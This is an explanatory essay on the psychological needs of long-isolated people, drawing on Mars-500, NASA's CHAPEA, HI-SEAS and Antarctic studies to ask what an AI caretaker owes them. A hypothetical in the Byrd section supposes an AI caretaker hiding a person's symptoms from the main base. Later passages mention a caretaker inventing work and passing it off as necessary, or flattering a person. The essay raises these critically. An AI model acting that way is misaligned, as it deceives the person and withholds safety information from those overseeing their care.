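# What an AI caretaker owes the mental health of a long-isolated person

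## Long isolation and the work of an AI caretaker

An AI caretaker is an AI system that looks after an isolated person through some mix of conversation, monitoring, advice and control of equipment. The person may be an astronaut, a member of a polar station's winter staff, or an older person who lives alone and rarely gets out. Some of these people go months or years with little or no human company. Psychologists began studying them decades before AI caretakers were possible, so most of what is known about their needs comes from crews and volunteers who had only each other, or nobody. Much of that research took place in what specialists call isolated and confined environments, which are places that people cannot readily leave and where they meet few or no others, such as a spacecraft or a polar station in winter.

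### Isolation and loneliness

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), defines social isolation as an objective lack of social connections and loneliness as the painful feeling that arises when people have fewer or poorer connections than they want. WHO estimates that isolation affects up to one in three older adults, but that estimate doesn't measure how many of them mind being isolated.

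Vyacheslav Korotki spent some two decades at Khodovarikha, apparently without getting lonely. Khodovarikha is a Russian weather station on a spit of land in the Barents Sea, an hour by helicopter from the nearest settlement. Every three hours he read the instruments and radioed the figures to a person he had never seen. The photographer Evgenia Arbugaeva describes staying with him in *In Russia's far north, legends and lives are frozen in time* (2020). In a New Yorker text reprinted as The Travel Club's *Weather Man*, she says that he does not get lonely at all, and in National Geographic's *The Arctic story hunter* (2022) she calls him a loner whom other people overwhelm. This is an admirer's testimony, and people can change what they say about solitude. The Italian caver Maurizio Montalbini once told a reporter that he would never repeat his time underground. According to Discover's *Why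 Cave Dwellers Enjoy Isolation*, he went down again in 2006, planning to stay three years, and came up after 235 days.

People can also grow lonely in constant company, as a crew did at Concordia, a French-Italian station in the Antarctic interior. Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, followed about a dozen crew members through a ten-month winter-over, a stay through the months when nobody can normally arrive or leave. The crew shared a cafeteria and a lounge, but their loneliness scores and reports of conflict rose. Wearable proximity sensors recorded less contact at the end than at the start, though some of that drop probably came from people leaving the sensors off. More company did not seem to help, since crew members tended to report more conflict and suspicion when they spent more time near the others.

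In *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, Menec, Newall and colleagues (2020) studied 30,079 Canadians aged 45 to 85. They classed 15.6% as isolated but not lonely, 6.7% as lonely but not isolated, and 3% as both. About 18 months later, 13.1% of those who were only isolated had high psychological distress, compared with 33.4% of those who were only lonely and 10.1% of those who were neither. After adjusting for income, health and other factors, the researchers found no more distress among people who were only isolated than among those who were neither.

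The overlap between isolation and loneliness depends heavily on how they are measured. In the Canadian figures, about one isolated person in six was also lonely. *Prevalence of social disconnection in the general adult population* (Hajdúk, Cviková and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,006 Slovak adults, put the share at 46%, using different questions and cut-offs. By either measure, a caretaker that counted only visits and phone calls would often misjudge who was lonely. The Canadian threshold for isolation was also low enough that somebody who lived alone and saw friends every few months could meet it, so applying the result to a person who sees nobody for a year is an inference.

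### How one isolation differs from another

*Human social isolation and stress* (Tonon, de Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies of people in quarantine, submarines, laboratories, polar stations and real or simulated spacecraft. In nearly all of these settings, stress was associated with longer stays, confinement, and a lack of contact and support. Besides length, four features distinguish the cases that matter here.

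The first difference is choice. Astronauts and polar staff apply, compete and train for their postings, while an older person isolated by failing knees or a husband's death neither chose isolation nor trained for it.

The expected length of isolation can also affect people before they have lived through it. In a 1968 experiment in the review, young men who expected to spend 20 days in a small room reported more anxiety and stress than men who expected to spend four. A known end date gives a stay a midpoint, which makes possible the third-quarter effect, a claimed drop in mood and morale just after halfway.

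Company also affects how people cope with isolation. A 1969 experiment compared students confined alone for a week with students confined together and students who came and went freely. Only those who were alone lost track of time and felt hostile and lonely. Groups have their own problems, including displacement, in which a crew directs its internal tension at outsiders such as mission control.

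The last feature is how soon rescue can come. Volunteers on a simulated space mission live sealed in on Earth, and they know help is minutes away. At Kanin Nos, another Russian weather station, bad weather could delay the medical helicopter for weeks. In *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions*, Rosenberg, Jannasch and colleagues (2022) allow nine months for an evacuation from Mars and three days for one from Antarctica, though the Antarctic figure can only be true outside the winter.

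| | Chosen? | Known end date? | Alone or in a group? | Rescue possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars crew | Yes | Yes, nearly three years off | Group of four to six | No; the journey home takes nine months |
| Antarctic winter crew | Yes | Yes, within about a year | Group; about a dozen at Concordia | Hardly ever before spring |
| Solo station keeper | Yes | Often not | Alone | Yes, perhaps weeks late |
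| Housebound older person | Rarely | No | Mostly alone | Yes, once somebody notices |

The Antarctic crew resembles the Mars crew on nearly every count, which is why space agencies are so interested in polar stations. The housebound person differs from both crews on all four counts. A finding about crews may still hold for that person, but anyone who applies it has to argue that it does.

Unlike people at a polar station, a crew on Mars can't hold a live conversation with family or a psychologist at home, because of communication delay, the time a message takes to travel between the crew and Earth. Rosenberg and colleagues list this delay as 1.25 seconds for the Moon and 3 to 22 minutes for Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. (Elsewhere in the same paper they write 5 to 35 minutes, but light covers the distances they quote, 35 to 250 million miles, in 3 to 22.) At the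 longest delay, the answer to a question arrives 44 minutes after it is sent. The operator, meaning the agency, company or family that deploys the caretaker and can change or withdraw it, therefore can't step in while something is going wrong, and the caretaker acts unsupervised for about the first three-quarters of an hour.

### Companion, monitor, adviser, controller

A caretaker can fill four roles. As a companion, it talks with the person or keeps them company without talking. As a monitor, it gathers signs of how they are doing, such as their sleep and the wording of their diary, and may pass these on. As an adviser, it advises the person or the operator on what to do. As a controller, it runs equipment the person depends on, such as the air supply, heating, medicine dispenser or outer door.

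People can keep each other company without talking. Evgenia Kostikova, who ran the Kanin Nos station with her partner, phoned her mother almost every day. Because she had little news, she often asked her mother to leave the phone on speaker and get on with the housework while she listened. It is hard to say what an AI companion could offer in place of this kind of company.

In the 2025 MIT doctoral thesis *Towards Intelligent Psycho-Social Support to Augment Behavioral Health Management in Isolated Environments*, Nguyen argues that a support system for deep space should predict who is at risk, assess a person's state accurately, and deliver a suitable countermeasure, meaning anything done to prevent or relieve the psychological effects of isolation. These abilities cover monitoring and some companionship and advice, but not equipment. Nguyen intends such systems to add to human connection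 without replacing it. One of the thesis's experiments gives a reason for modest expectations of the companion role, since lonelier participants were less comfortable reflecting on their lives with a chatbot and engaged with it less, although their behaviour showed benefits similar to other people's. The participants came from the general public, so the finding is only weak evidence about crews.

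Each role is manageable alone, but problems arise when one system holds several. An episode from 1934 gives some idea of how. That March, the American admiral Richard Byrd moved alone into Advance Base, a small hut on the Antarctic ice, to take weather readings through the polar night. Schwob's *Byrd Expedition Ghostwriter* describes what followed. The hut was badly ventilated, and carbon monoxide slowly poisoned him. His radio messages became less coherent, the men at the main base grew worried, and after two failed attempts a rescue party reached him in August. *Byrd Ill for Weeks*, a press report from that month in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, bore the headline "Would not call for help". A winter rescue would have endangered his men, but his motives for not calling are less certain than the poisoning, because the expedition's publicist scripted the broadcasts and had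 an interest in presenting him as a hero.

Suppose Byrd had had an AI caretaker in the hut, acting as both his confidant and his health monitor. With nobody else to tell, he tells it about his headaches and asks it to keep them from the main base. If it agrees, it fails as a monitor and he may die. If it reports him, he has good reason to tell it nothing more, and it loses its best source of information about his health. It may also be able to shut off the kerosene burner, which is poisoning him but also keeping him from freezing.

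Advice changes in the same way. "Better not go out tonight" is closer to an order when it comes from the system that controls the airlock than when it comes from a friend, who would only be making a suggestion. A person who suspects that honest answers will lose them a walk outside, or a place on the next mission, will answer less honestly.

### Questionnaires and small crews

Researchers mostly find out how people in isolation feel by asking them, often with standard questionnaires. On the Profile of Mood States, people rate how well a list of adjectives fits their recent mood, which yields scores for tension, depression, anger, vigour, fatigue and confusion. The Beck Depression Inventory has 21 groups of statements about symptoms such as sadness and poor sleep, and a higher total score means more severe depression. The Perceived Stress Scale measures how unpredictable, uncontrollable and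 overloaded life has felt over the past month.

The fourth, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale, has 20 items. One of them, according to *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales*, covers how often people feel that they lack companionship. Each item scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* counted a total above 43 as high loneliness. The Slovak survey used a three-question version.

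All of these rest on what people are willing to admit, and an astronaut who hopes to fly again may not admit much.

The larger weakness of these questionnaires is how few people fill them in. The Antarctic studies in the review by Tonon and colleagues had between 11 and 27 participants each, and one simulated mission had three. In groups that small, one person can move the average. At Concordia, the feeling that other people's remarks and glances are aimed at oneself rose between the third and sixth months, from an average of 18.5 to 22.4 on a scale that starts at 16. One crew member had extreme scores for suspicion, but the rise held up when Cantisani and colleagues repeated the comparison without that person. Even so, the finding is based on twelve people and is only borderline statistically significant. The published probability of 0.03 fits a test for a rise only; the usual test, for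 change in either direction, would give about 0.06. A separate model using all four rounds of questionnaires did give a result in the same direction.

Crew members are not independent cases, because a quarrel can spoil the winter for the whole crew. The 18 people Rosenberg and colleagues studied made up three crews on three simulated missions, so for any mood that spreads through a group, the sample size is closer to three.

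Another problem is that polar programmes and space agencies choose healthy, well-educated, mostly male applicants and prepare them for hardship. So Tonon and colleagues think that Antarctic results understate many people's reactions to unexpected isolation. That seems right, but polar crews also endure months of darkness and severe cold, which a pensioner in a heated flat does not. For older people, the results could therefore understate or overstate the effects of isolation.

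### What "owes" can mean

What an AI caretaker owes a person can mean either the duties of its operator or the standards for the system's own conduct. The operator, which may be a space agency, a company or a family, decides what the caretaker records, who reads those records, which doors it controls and how long it stays in service. Operators have duties in the ordinary sense, and others can hold them to account. Standards for the system's conduct cover, for instance, whether it tells the person that it will pass on what they say, or whether it flatters them. One can set such standards, and test a system against them, without settling whether software can have obligations.

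An AI caretaker and its operator can each fail when the other has not. If the operator shuts the service down with a week's notice after the caretaker has behaved impeccably for three years, the failure is the operator's. A caretaker might also tell a frightened man whatever calms him, even though its operator has taken every reasonable care.

Three problems test both senses. A person is dependent on an AI companion when relying on it harms them, or makes it harder for them to lose the companion or return to human company. Heavy use alone does not prove dependence. Crowding out happens when time with an AI companion replaces time with people, as when an older woman stops ringing her sister because the companion is easier. A man alone at a weather station has hardly any time with people to lose, so whether the companion crowds them out may become clear only when he goes home.

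An isolated person may also ask to give up some safety for the sake of wellbeing, for example by having the bedroom camera turned off or spending an hour outside alone. The right response depends largely on the person's decision-making capacity, the ability to understand a choice, weigh it and hold to it, judged for that choice at that time. Byrd presumably had capacity in March, when he accepted the risks of the hut. By July he had carbon monoxide in his blood, and his wish to be left there deserved closer scrutiny.

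The remaining problem is monotony. Arbugaeva once asked Korotki how he could live alone with every day the same. He told her that she had too many expectations and that the days were not the same. That day, he said, there had been a bright aurora and a rare layer of thin ice on the sea, and the stars were back after a week of cloud. But Korotki had chosen the place, and he went outside every three hours to look at the sky for his job, while a crew in a sealed module has no weather to observe.

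## Mars-500: monotony over 520 days

Six men lived in sealed modules in Moscow from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. Russia's Institute for Biomedical Problems ran this simulated mission, Mars-500, to learn what a flight to Mars and back might do to a crew. The men were never in real danger, and any of them could quit at any time. They had company, regular meals and a surgeon among them. Apart from their families and the outdoors, they mostly lacked variety, which makes Mars-500 a good case for studying the effects of monotony.

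Scientific American's *6 Mock Mars Explorers Emerge from 17-Month "Mission"* names the crew as Alexey Sitev, Sukhrob Kamolov and Alexandr Smoleevski from Russia, Diego Urbina from Italy, Romain Charles from France and Wang Yue from China. The men, aged 27 to 38, shared 550 cubic metres and worked a five-day week, with breakfast at eight, maintenance in the morning, and experiments and exercise in the afternoon. Between days 54 and 470 the organisers delayed messages to and from the crew, as distance would on a real flight. They also staged emergencies, including a power failure on day 181. The crew simulated orbiting Mars from day 244 to day 273, and three of them walked on a mock Martian surface.

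For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014), Basner, Dinges and colleagues gave the crew the Profile of Mood States and the Beck Depression Inventory every week, leaving out the inventory's question about suicidal thoughts. A weekly form asked about conflicts with crewmates or mission control. One day a week, each man also took a three-minute attention test in the morning and again in the evening, pressing a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen. The men completed every test and questionnaire. They also wore wrist recorders that logged movement and light every minute. *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis* (2013), by the same team, reported the findings on sleep and activity.

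### What happened to each man

On average the crew did well. Depression scores stayed low, nobody left early, and the debriefings turned up no serious unresolved conflict. But the average is a poor description of most of the six. (The researchers identified each man only by a letter and withheld his nationality and his role.)

One man reported depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks. They were usually slight, and his score reached the range for mild depression in seven of 74 weeks and the range for moderate depression in one. His most common complaints included tiredness and changes in sleep, but also guilt and a feeling of being punished. He rated himself unhappier, sicker and more mentally tired than any other crew member rated himself. His symptoms increased in the second half of the mission.

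Another man had growing trouble falling asleep. He averaged 6.54 hours of sleep a day, compared with 7.39 for the whole crew, and he was the only one whose sleep shortened as the mission went on. He accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses on the attention test and 48% of the false starts, when an equal share would have been 17%. Basner and colleagues point out that such lapses could be dangerous while a crew is docking a spacecraft or working outside it.

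Two men drifted off the crew's schedule. One lived on a day of almost exactly 25 hours, so his bedtime moved about an hour later each day and came back to where it started about every three and a half weeks. The other slept at night and again during the day, and his naps grew longer towards the end of the mission. For a fifth of the mission, one of these two was either the only man asleep or the only man awake. When the researchers asked each man after the mission which two crewmates he had communicated with most, nobody named the man who napped.

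The researchers detected no disturbance in the remaining two men. Their sleep did not change, and their crewmates most often named these two as the people they talked to. One of them was 1.85 times as active while awake as the rest of the crew.

On the weekly forms, the crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another. That could reflect displacement, real grievances against the controllers, or both. The ratio is less reliable than it looks because a dispute lasting three weeks could count three times, and 85% of the reports came from two people, the man with depressive symptoms and the man with insomnia. The dates don't suggest that boredom caused the conflicts with mission control. The men reported 23 of them in the eight months before the Mars phase, 6 during that 30-day phase, when they were busiest with new tasks, and 12 in the eight duller months that followed.

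### Stable differences and frank answers

For each questionnaire scale, Basner and colleagues worked out how much of the variation came from differences between the men, and how much came from one man's answers changing from week to week. They used a ratio called the intraclass correlation:

variation between men ÷ (variation between men + variation within each man)

The ratio averaged 0.55 across the scales, which means that 55% of the variation in the six men's answers came from lasting differences between them. For mental fatigue it reached 0.79. These differences appeared fairly early and persisted, so the researchers suggested that a trial much shorter than 520 days might identify who is likely to struggle.

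In a crew of six, one man can account for much of such a figure. The ratio for depression was 0.68, but only one man reported symptoms with any frequency, and three of the others ticked no items in 74 weeks.

Lasting differences between the men's answers may also reflect differences in frankness. Before the mission the men took a test of social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in flattering terms. The man with depressive symptoms had the lowest score, so he may have been the unhappiest member of the crew or only the most candid. The man who napped scored much higher, and he was one of the three who never reported a symptom on the depression questionnaire. The test is an imperfect guide to frankness, because the man with insomnia also scored high and still reported plenty of stress. Napping is not evidence of distress, but a caretaker that relied on the depression questionnaire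 would have had no hint that the man who napped kept a partly different schedule from his crewmates, which his wrist recorder showed clearly.

### How the days became monotonous

Wang Yue kept a log as a member of the crew and was later first author of a study of it. *During the Long Way to Mars* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2014) combines that log with interviews from a week after the mission ended. By this account, the men were enthusiastic for the first two or three months, then became low and listless until the Mars landing approached and their mood improved. After the landing, they had nothing new to look forward to. They repeated the same experiments, ate dehydrated food and slept badly at the thought that almost half the time remained. Most of them lost interest in talking and shut themselves in their cabins, and even new mail hardly excited them. This lasted four or five months, until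 two or three months before the end of the mission.

Charles made a similar complaint in a diary entry quoted by Scientific American. After more than a year of identical experiments on identical equipment, he wrote, it was sometimes hard to feel as interested as in the first session, but he insisted that the crew still worked as efficiently as before. He also called August and September 2011 (days 425 to 485, in the last quarter of the mission) dull, apart from "a few colourful days". Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect in any of their measures, although Wang and colleagues thought they saw a similar pattern.

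The measurements suggest how monotony developed. The men rated their workload highest in the first 130 days and lower after that. Message delays had also slowed their communication with the ground. On average they slept more, and they moved less "even when awake and active", as Dinges told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY in *Psychological hazards of exploration*. The modules had clocks but no dawn, weather or seasons. The human body clock tends to run slightly slow, and morning light normally corrects it. Without that light, at least one man's body clock apparently ran on its own cycle rather than a 24-hour day.

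The crew also spent less time together. On two days a week the men carried small radio sensors that recorded who was near whom. Johannes, Sitev and colleagues (2015), in *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, found that shared time declined moderately over the mission, similar to the decline measured at Concordia, and that groups of three or four gathered mostly in the first half. Only about two-thirds of the recordings were complete, largely because the men had not charged the batteries enough.

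These changes may plausibly have fed one another. A man with little to do might sleep longer and at odder hours, and so miss meals with the others and have even less reason to get up. Mars-500 can't confirm this, because no comparison crew lived in the same modules with more varied work. The pattern of the crew's activity suggests that the cramped space was not the whole cause. Activity fell steeply at first, kept falling slowly through the middle of the mission, and rose sharply near the end, when the men were still in the same modules but were about to go home.

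### Ratings of unpleasant pictures

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the crew's emotional reactions changed. In eight sessions between days 64 and 512, each man rated 50 photographs on a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Their subjects ranged from babies and household objects to snakes and bleeding. Fifteen photographs were the same in every session, and the other 35 were new each time.

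The men's ratings of new unpleasant pictures drifted up towards neutral. On days 366 and 421, the difference between these ratings and those of pleasant pictures no longer quite reached statistical significance. Five of the six men showed the change. Higher ratings of unpleasant pictures tended to go with worse mood and less energy. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may have been a defence in which the men, under growing stress, were reluctant to face images that could make them feel worse and so rated them as less unpleasant.

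If that is right, a caretaker that judges mood by the tone of a person's remarks could make a serious mistake, because milder reactions to bad news might mean the person is doing worse. But the evidence is weak, because ratings of the 15 repeated pictures did not drift. Either the men remembered their earlier answers, or the new unpleasant pictures in the later sessions were milder, which would also explain why nearly everybody's ratings moved the same way.

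### What relieves monotony

The strongest evidence from Mars-500 supports giving isolated people new and demanding work. The crew knew the Mars landing was a simulation in Moscow, yet they remembered that period as uplifting. It involved spacesuits, a robot to drive and a period of bed rest with the head tilted down, and Wang and colleagues report that these strains raised the crew's energy. Blood levels of noradrenaline, a stress hormone, rose by about half between days 168 and 249. They were higher still on day 300, almost a month after the Mars phase ended, so the excitement of the landing cannot be the whole explanation.

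*Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (Sharp, Kelson and colleagues, 2025) also lists surprise gifts, celebrations, entertainment and messages from family or celebrities among the usual countermeasures. It is hard to tell from Mars-500 how well these work, but the crew's indifference to new mail in the dull months is discouraging. Celebrations can also go wrong. In an earlier simulation at the same institute, one volunteer quit on day 63, which Basner and colleagues attribute to a conflict at a New Year's celebration.

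Every space crew has scheduled exercise to protect muscles and bones, but Mars-500 offers only weak evidence that exercise relieves monotony. The most active man was one of the two who had no trouble, but he may have moved more because he felt well. Regular exercise sessions also did not prevent the overall fall in activity.

Virtual nature scenes have had more formal testing. Sharp and colleagues searched for studies that used virtual reality or AI to improve mood in space and other isolated settings. Of 3,390 records up to April 2024, 19 qualified. All 19 were about virtual reality, and none tested an AI system.

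In one of these trials, from 2017, Anderson and colleagues gave 18 people a stressful task and then showed them 15-minute scenes of beaches, the Irish countryside and, for comparison, an indoor room. The natural scenes lowered negative mood and a skin-based measure of stress, but not a heartbeat-based one. In 2022, Abbott and Diaz-Artiles had 10 young adults explore a virtual landscape after a stressful task, once with matching scents and once without. Negative mood and anxiety fell after the scented version.

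Neither trial had much to do with monotony. The experimenters agitated people and then calmed them for 15 minutes, but a crew member in the fourteenth month of a mission may need stimulation instead. A later study by Anderson and colleagues came closer to real conditions, with 43 people at a military base and in two simulated missions, many of whom watched scenes repeatedly over weeks. They found nature scenes more restorative than other scenes, but their mood did not differ significantly. For now, virtual nature looks like a reasonable way to unwind after a bad day, but nobody has shown that it can make up for a year without variety.

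### NASA's two year-long simulations

NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA) project has since shut two crews of four into a 3D-printed habitat in Houston, each for 378 days. The habitat has a floor area of about 158 square metres. When the first crew came out in July 2024, its medical officer, Nathan Jones, said the time "went by quickly" (Fortune, 2024).

The second CHAPEA crew, Ross Elder, Ellen Ellis, James Spicer and Matthew Montgomery, entered the simulated Mars habitat on 19 October 2025 and left on 31 October 2026. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, NASA, 2026) describes a year without windows, outside sounds or live calls to family and friends. *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that messages took up to 22 minutes each way and that the mission included a simulated two-week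 loss of contact.

The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* that Ellis, the medical officer, called the mission "a hell of a year" and described the crew as living in captivity of their own free will. Her main lesson was that a Mars crew needs a closely integrated team on the ground. Spicer, the flight engineer, compared the year to life on a submarine, where the crew kept count of everything down to the dish soap. Delay also discouraged casual contact. Elder, the commander, told Kluger (2026) in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* that adding a thumbs-up emoji to a message would hold it up by another four minutes.

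When NASA described the crew's return on 9 November 2026, it had published no results from the second mission and gave no date for publishing them. The crew's first remarks are a poor substitute for those results. When the Mars-500 crew emerged in 2011, Sitev announced that everybody was in good health and ready to continue. The insomnia, the depressive symptoms and the 25-hour day became known only when the data were published.

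### What a caretaker could do

An AI caretaker should learn early what is normal for each person. The man with insomnia slept less than the crew's average, which may be harmless in a naturally short sleeper, but comparing his sleep with his own nights early in the mission would have shown that it was decreasing.

A personal baseline can also mislead. The man with depressive symptoms had them nearly every week, so a system that used his first month as the baseline would have treated his distress as normal for him. The caretaker therefore needs records from before the isolation, which Basner and colleagues mostly lacked, and some fixed thresholds that apply to everyone. Establishing a baseline is presumably even harder with an older person living alone, because a caretaker will often arrive after the isolation has begun and may have to ask relatives what the person used to be like.

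Johannes and colleagues argue that information about a crew's relationships should go to the crew and not to the ground. Their main aim is to keep any one member from becoming isolated from the group. It might have been enough to tell the man who napped that he had hardly eaten with the others for two weeks. He would also have had less reason to hide things from a system that told him first. This privacy has to end when someone is in danger, as Byrd was in his hut.

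A caretaker should protect sleep even when nobody complains about it. After the simulation, Basner told Penn Today that missions need to maintain the Earth's daily rhythm along with sleep and activity. A caretaker could keep meals at fixed times and, if it controls the lighting, brighten the mornings and dim the evenings. It is less clear whether it should have moved the man with the 25-hour day back to a 24-hour one, since he reported no distress. But he was missing out on his crewmates' company and might have performed badly on daytime tasks. These reasons are weaker for somebody who lives alone and has no shift to cover, provided that the odd hours don't make them miss visits or phone calls.

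The caretaker should also leave people work that matters. A system that can run the air supply, tend the plants and count supplies could take over most of a crew's chores, but on the Mars-500 evidence that might be a mistake after the first busy months. The caretaker should not invent work and pass it off as necessary, because a crew that saw through one such task would doubt the real ones. Charles wrote in his diary that the crew looked forward to learning the conclusions of all the studies. Where early results would not spoil an experiment, the caretaker could instead show the crew what their repeated measurements had already revealed.

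Entertainment is the easiest thing for an AI system to supply, but a companion that can produce endless new stories and games gives a person who is already moving less another reason to stay in the cabin. The Mars-500 crew withdrew to their cabins even without such a companion, and having one could plausibly have made matters worse. The landing supports this concern, because the novelty that lifted the crew's spirits came with physical effort and a shared purpose.

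On the other hand, the men may have withdrawn because of low spirits that good entertainment would have relieved. None of these studies tested AI entertainment, and watching a film after a day's work doesn't indicate a problem. The objection therefore applies mainly to unlimited entertainment for one person alone, especially if it starts by itself whenever that person is idle. It applies much less to a game that needs three players, or a serial that stops after an hour. A caretaker with access to wrist recordings could also check the effect on each person. If somebody moves less and sees less of the others as their viewing increases, the caretaker should tell them and suggest another activity.

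## The third-quarter slump, tested in Antarctica and Hawaii

Mars-500 produced no measurable third-quarter effect, but the idea is older than that mission. In 1991 Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning gave the name "third-quarter phenomenon" to a pattern that people at cold-weather bases had described. Chaplains, police officers and base commanders remembered February as the hardest part of the winter, although the worst cold was over by then. More couples sought marriage counselling, and more people had accidents, got into fights or missed work. Things improved a little before the end. The evidence was all anecdotal. Bechtel and Berning thought the pattern might occur in any stressful stay of fixed length, including in space.

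The usual explanation for the slump is that people count the days. Past the midpoint, as Van Wijk explains in *Coping During Conventional Submarine Missions* (2018), they realise that just as much confinement lies ahead. By then the novelty has gone. In the last quarter, their mood improves because the end is near.

The third-quarter hypothesis predicts that mood will be lowest in the third quarter and recover in the fourth, whatever the length of the stay. The low point should fall around days 12 to 17 of a 23-day submarine patrol, and around days 183 to 274 of a year in a sealed habitat. Finding that people are worse off in the second half isn't enough to confirm this, because a steady decline would produce the same result. A low point in the Antarctic winter isn't enough either. The third quarter of a winter-over usually coincides with the harshest season, when people can no longer go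 outside for recreation, and that could lower their mood regardless of how much of the stay is left.

### Averages over many stays

The largest test, *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (Hawkes and Norris, 2017), pooled 21 studies with 1,826 participants. Negative mood did not peak in August or September, the third-quarter point of an Antarctic deployment, where Bechtel and Berning's account would place the peak. It was higher at the start of deployments than at the end, in both summer and winter, which also counts against a steady decline in mood.

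An average can hide slumps that come at different times for different people. To test for this, the same team searched for groups whose moods followed different courses among 423 members of the Australian Antarctic programme. *Mood fluctuation in Antarctic expeditioners* (Hawkes, Norris and colleagues, 2019) found that a single curve described everybody best. This is the best evidence for some kind of common timetable, but it doesn't establish a third-quarter slump, since a shared curve can have its low point anywhere. The best-fitting curve may also fit many individuals badly. *Profiles of resilient psychosocial function during three isolated ski expeditions* (2023), a study of daily diaries from seven people in the High Arctic, found notable variation both between people and from day to day in the same person.

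In *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* (2021), Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova review three decades of research and likewise find little evidence of a typical slump in space or in simulations. They cite studies of 30 astronauts and cosmonauts who spent four to seven months on the Russian station Mir or the International Space Station. Neither mood nor the crews' ratings of their social environment differed significantly between quarters. They also cite *Long-duration space exploration and emotional health* (2018), a review by Alfano, Bower and colleagues of 26 reports from spaceflight, polar stays and long simulations. Thirteen reports suggested no change in negative emotion over time, and in the rest it rose or fell. Counting reports gives a crew of five as much weight as a group of fifty, and small studies can easily miss a real slump. But a strong effect on nearly everybody would surely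 have turned up more often.

The best evidence for a third-quarter slump comes from private journals that 20 astronauts kept on the International Space Station. A researcher named Stuster scored the entries as positive, negative or neutral, and judged that the balance worsened in the third quarter for 14 of the 20. For entries about adjusting to life on board, which Stuster considered closest to morale, it worsened for 17. Kanas and colleagues object that Stuster judged the graphs by eye and reported no statistics. If each astronaut were as likely to improve as to worsen, chance would produce 14 or more declines about once in 17 tries, so that result is weak evidence. It would produce 17 or more less than once in 700, so something probably did worsen. But these counts can't distinguish a third-quarter slump from a steady decline throughout the mission without data from the other quarters.

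Van Wijk's submarine study tests the claim that length doesn't matter. Every fourth day of a 23-day patrol, 30 submariners reported how much they were using various ways of coping. The total was lowest in the third quarter, as the theory predicts. But Van Wijk reads the figures mainly as a small general decline, and warns that the questionnaire wasn't designed to yield a single total. A low total is also hard to interpret, because people may report less coping when they are worn out or when they have less to cope with.

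Wilson (2011), in *The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel*, proposed a looser version, in which discomfort often comes in the second half of a stay, usually in the third quarter, but may last into the fourth. This version fits more of the evidence, mostly because it rules out fewer outcomes. If the low may continue to the last day, the theory no longer predicts the recovery that would distinguish a third-quarter slump from ordinary strain that builds up over time.

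### Three crews on a Hawaiian volcano

The Hawaii Space Exploration Analog and Simulation (HI-SEAS) allows a test of the slump without a polar night. Between 2014 and 2017, three crews of six lived in a dome about 2,500 metres up Mauna Loa, two for eight months and one for twelve. Messages took 20 minutes each way. Each crew shared about 120 square metres, and each person had a private space smaller than a walk-in closet, with thin walls that let sound through. Rosenberg and colleagues followed these 18 people with questionnaires, hair samples and, for some, urine samples and wristbands.

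Psychological and social signs of stress dropped sharply just before halfway and rose sharply after it. But the crews did not generally recover in the last quarter. Their perceived stress stayed high, and they had ups and downs until they left. Rosenberg and colleagues think this better fits an older theory, in which people begin alert, go through a period of loss and regret, and then swing between highs and lows to the end.

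The timing also counts against a third-quarter effect. On the two missions with activity data, one of eight months and one of twelve, the crews were least active six to seven months in, and perceived stress rose between the fifth and seventh months. Month seven falls in the last quarter of an eight-month stay but just past the middle of a twelve-month one. If the slump depended on the fraction of the stay completed, it should have come about two months later on the longer mission. These crews seem instead to have struggled after about half a year, however long they had left. Two crews are too few to establish that, since a failed battery or a bad quarrel in the same month could produce the same timing.

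The method also limits the study, because it can indicate when people were at their worst but not how bad that was. For each person and each measure, software sorted the readings into two or three groups, and the researchers labelled the worst group "stressed". This procedure will find stressed periods in anybody, including someone who was content all year and slightly less content in May.

### A winter of rising suspicion at Concordia

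The study of the Concordia crew that grew lonelier in constant company shows in more detail how relationships change. Cantisani and colleagues collected data in months 1, 3, 6 and 9 of a ten-month stay, or roughly once per quarter. In each round, crew members spent two weeks wearing a chest sensor during the day, which detected other wearers who were face to face with them within about a metre and a half. They then filled in questionnaires on loneliness, suspicion, conflict, cohesion (how united the crew felt) and their own performance.

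Cantisani and colleagues describe a progressive decline. Cohesion and self-rated performance fell as loneliness and conflict rose. French and Italian crew members also spent more and more of their time with compatriots, especially in month 9. This looks more like gradual deterioration than a third-quarter slump, in which month 6 would have been the worst and month 9 better.

The link between time spent near others and suspicion is surprising, because in most other settings people with more contact do better. Cohesion and self-rated performance also tended to be lower when crew members had more contact than usual for them. Several explanations are possible. The sensors could not distinguish a friendly chat from an argument, and work rosters forced some people together. Someone caught between two factions may have had a lot of contact but enjoyed little of it. Suspicious people also tend to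 want more space, which a crowded station can't provide.

Another reason for caution is that the sensor data show daily contact falling over the winter, while the paper's discussion says it tended to increase. If contact increased, it may be linked to suspicion only because both rose with time. If it fell, the link is more striking but harder to explain, because suspicion was rising as people saw less of one another. Until this is resolved, the finding supports only the modest conclusion that more time together is not by itself a sign that a crew is doing well.

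The study also covers only one crew. Two of its members left for medical reasons after the first round and newcomers replaced them, which could unsettle any small group. Cantisani and colleagues point to earlier research on three winter crews at the South Pole, whose social networks and moods developed quite differently from year to year.

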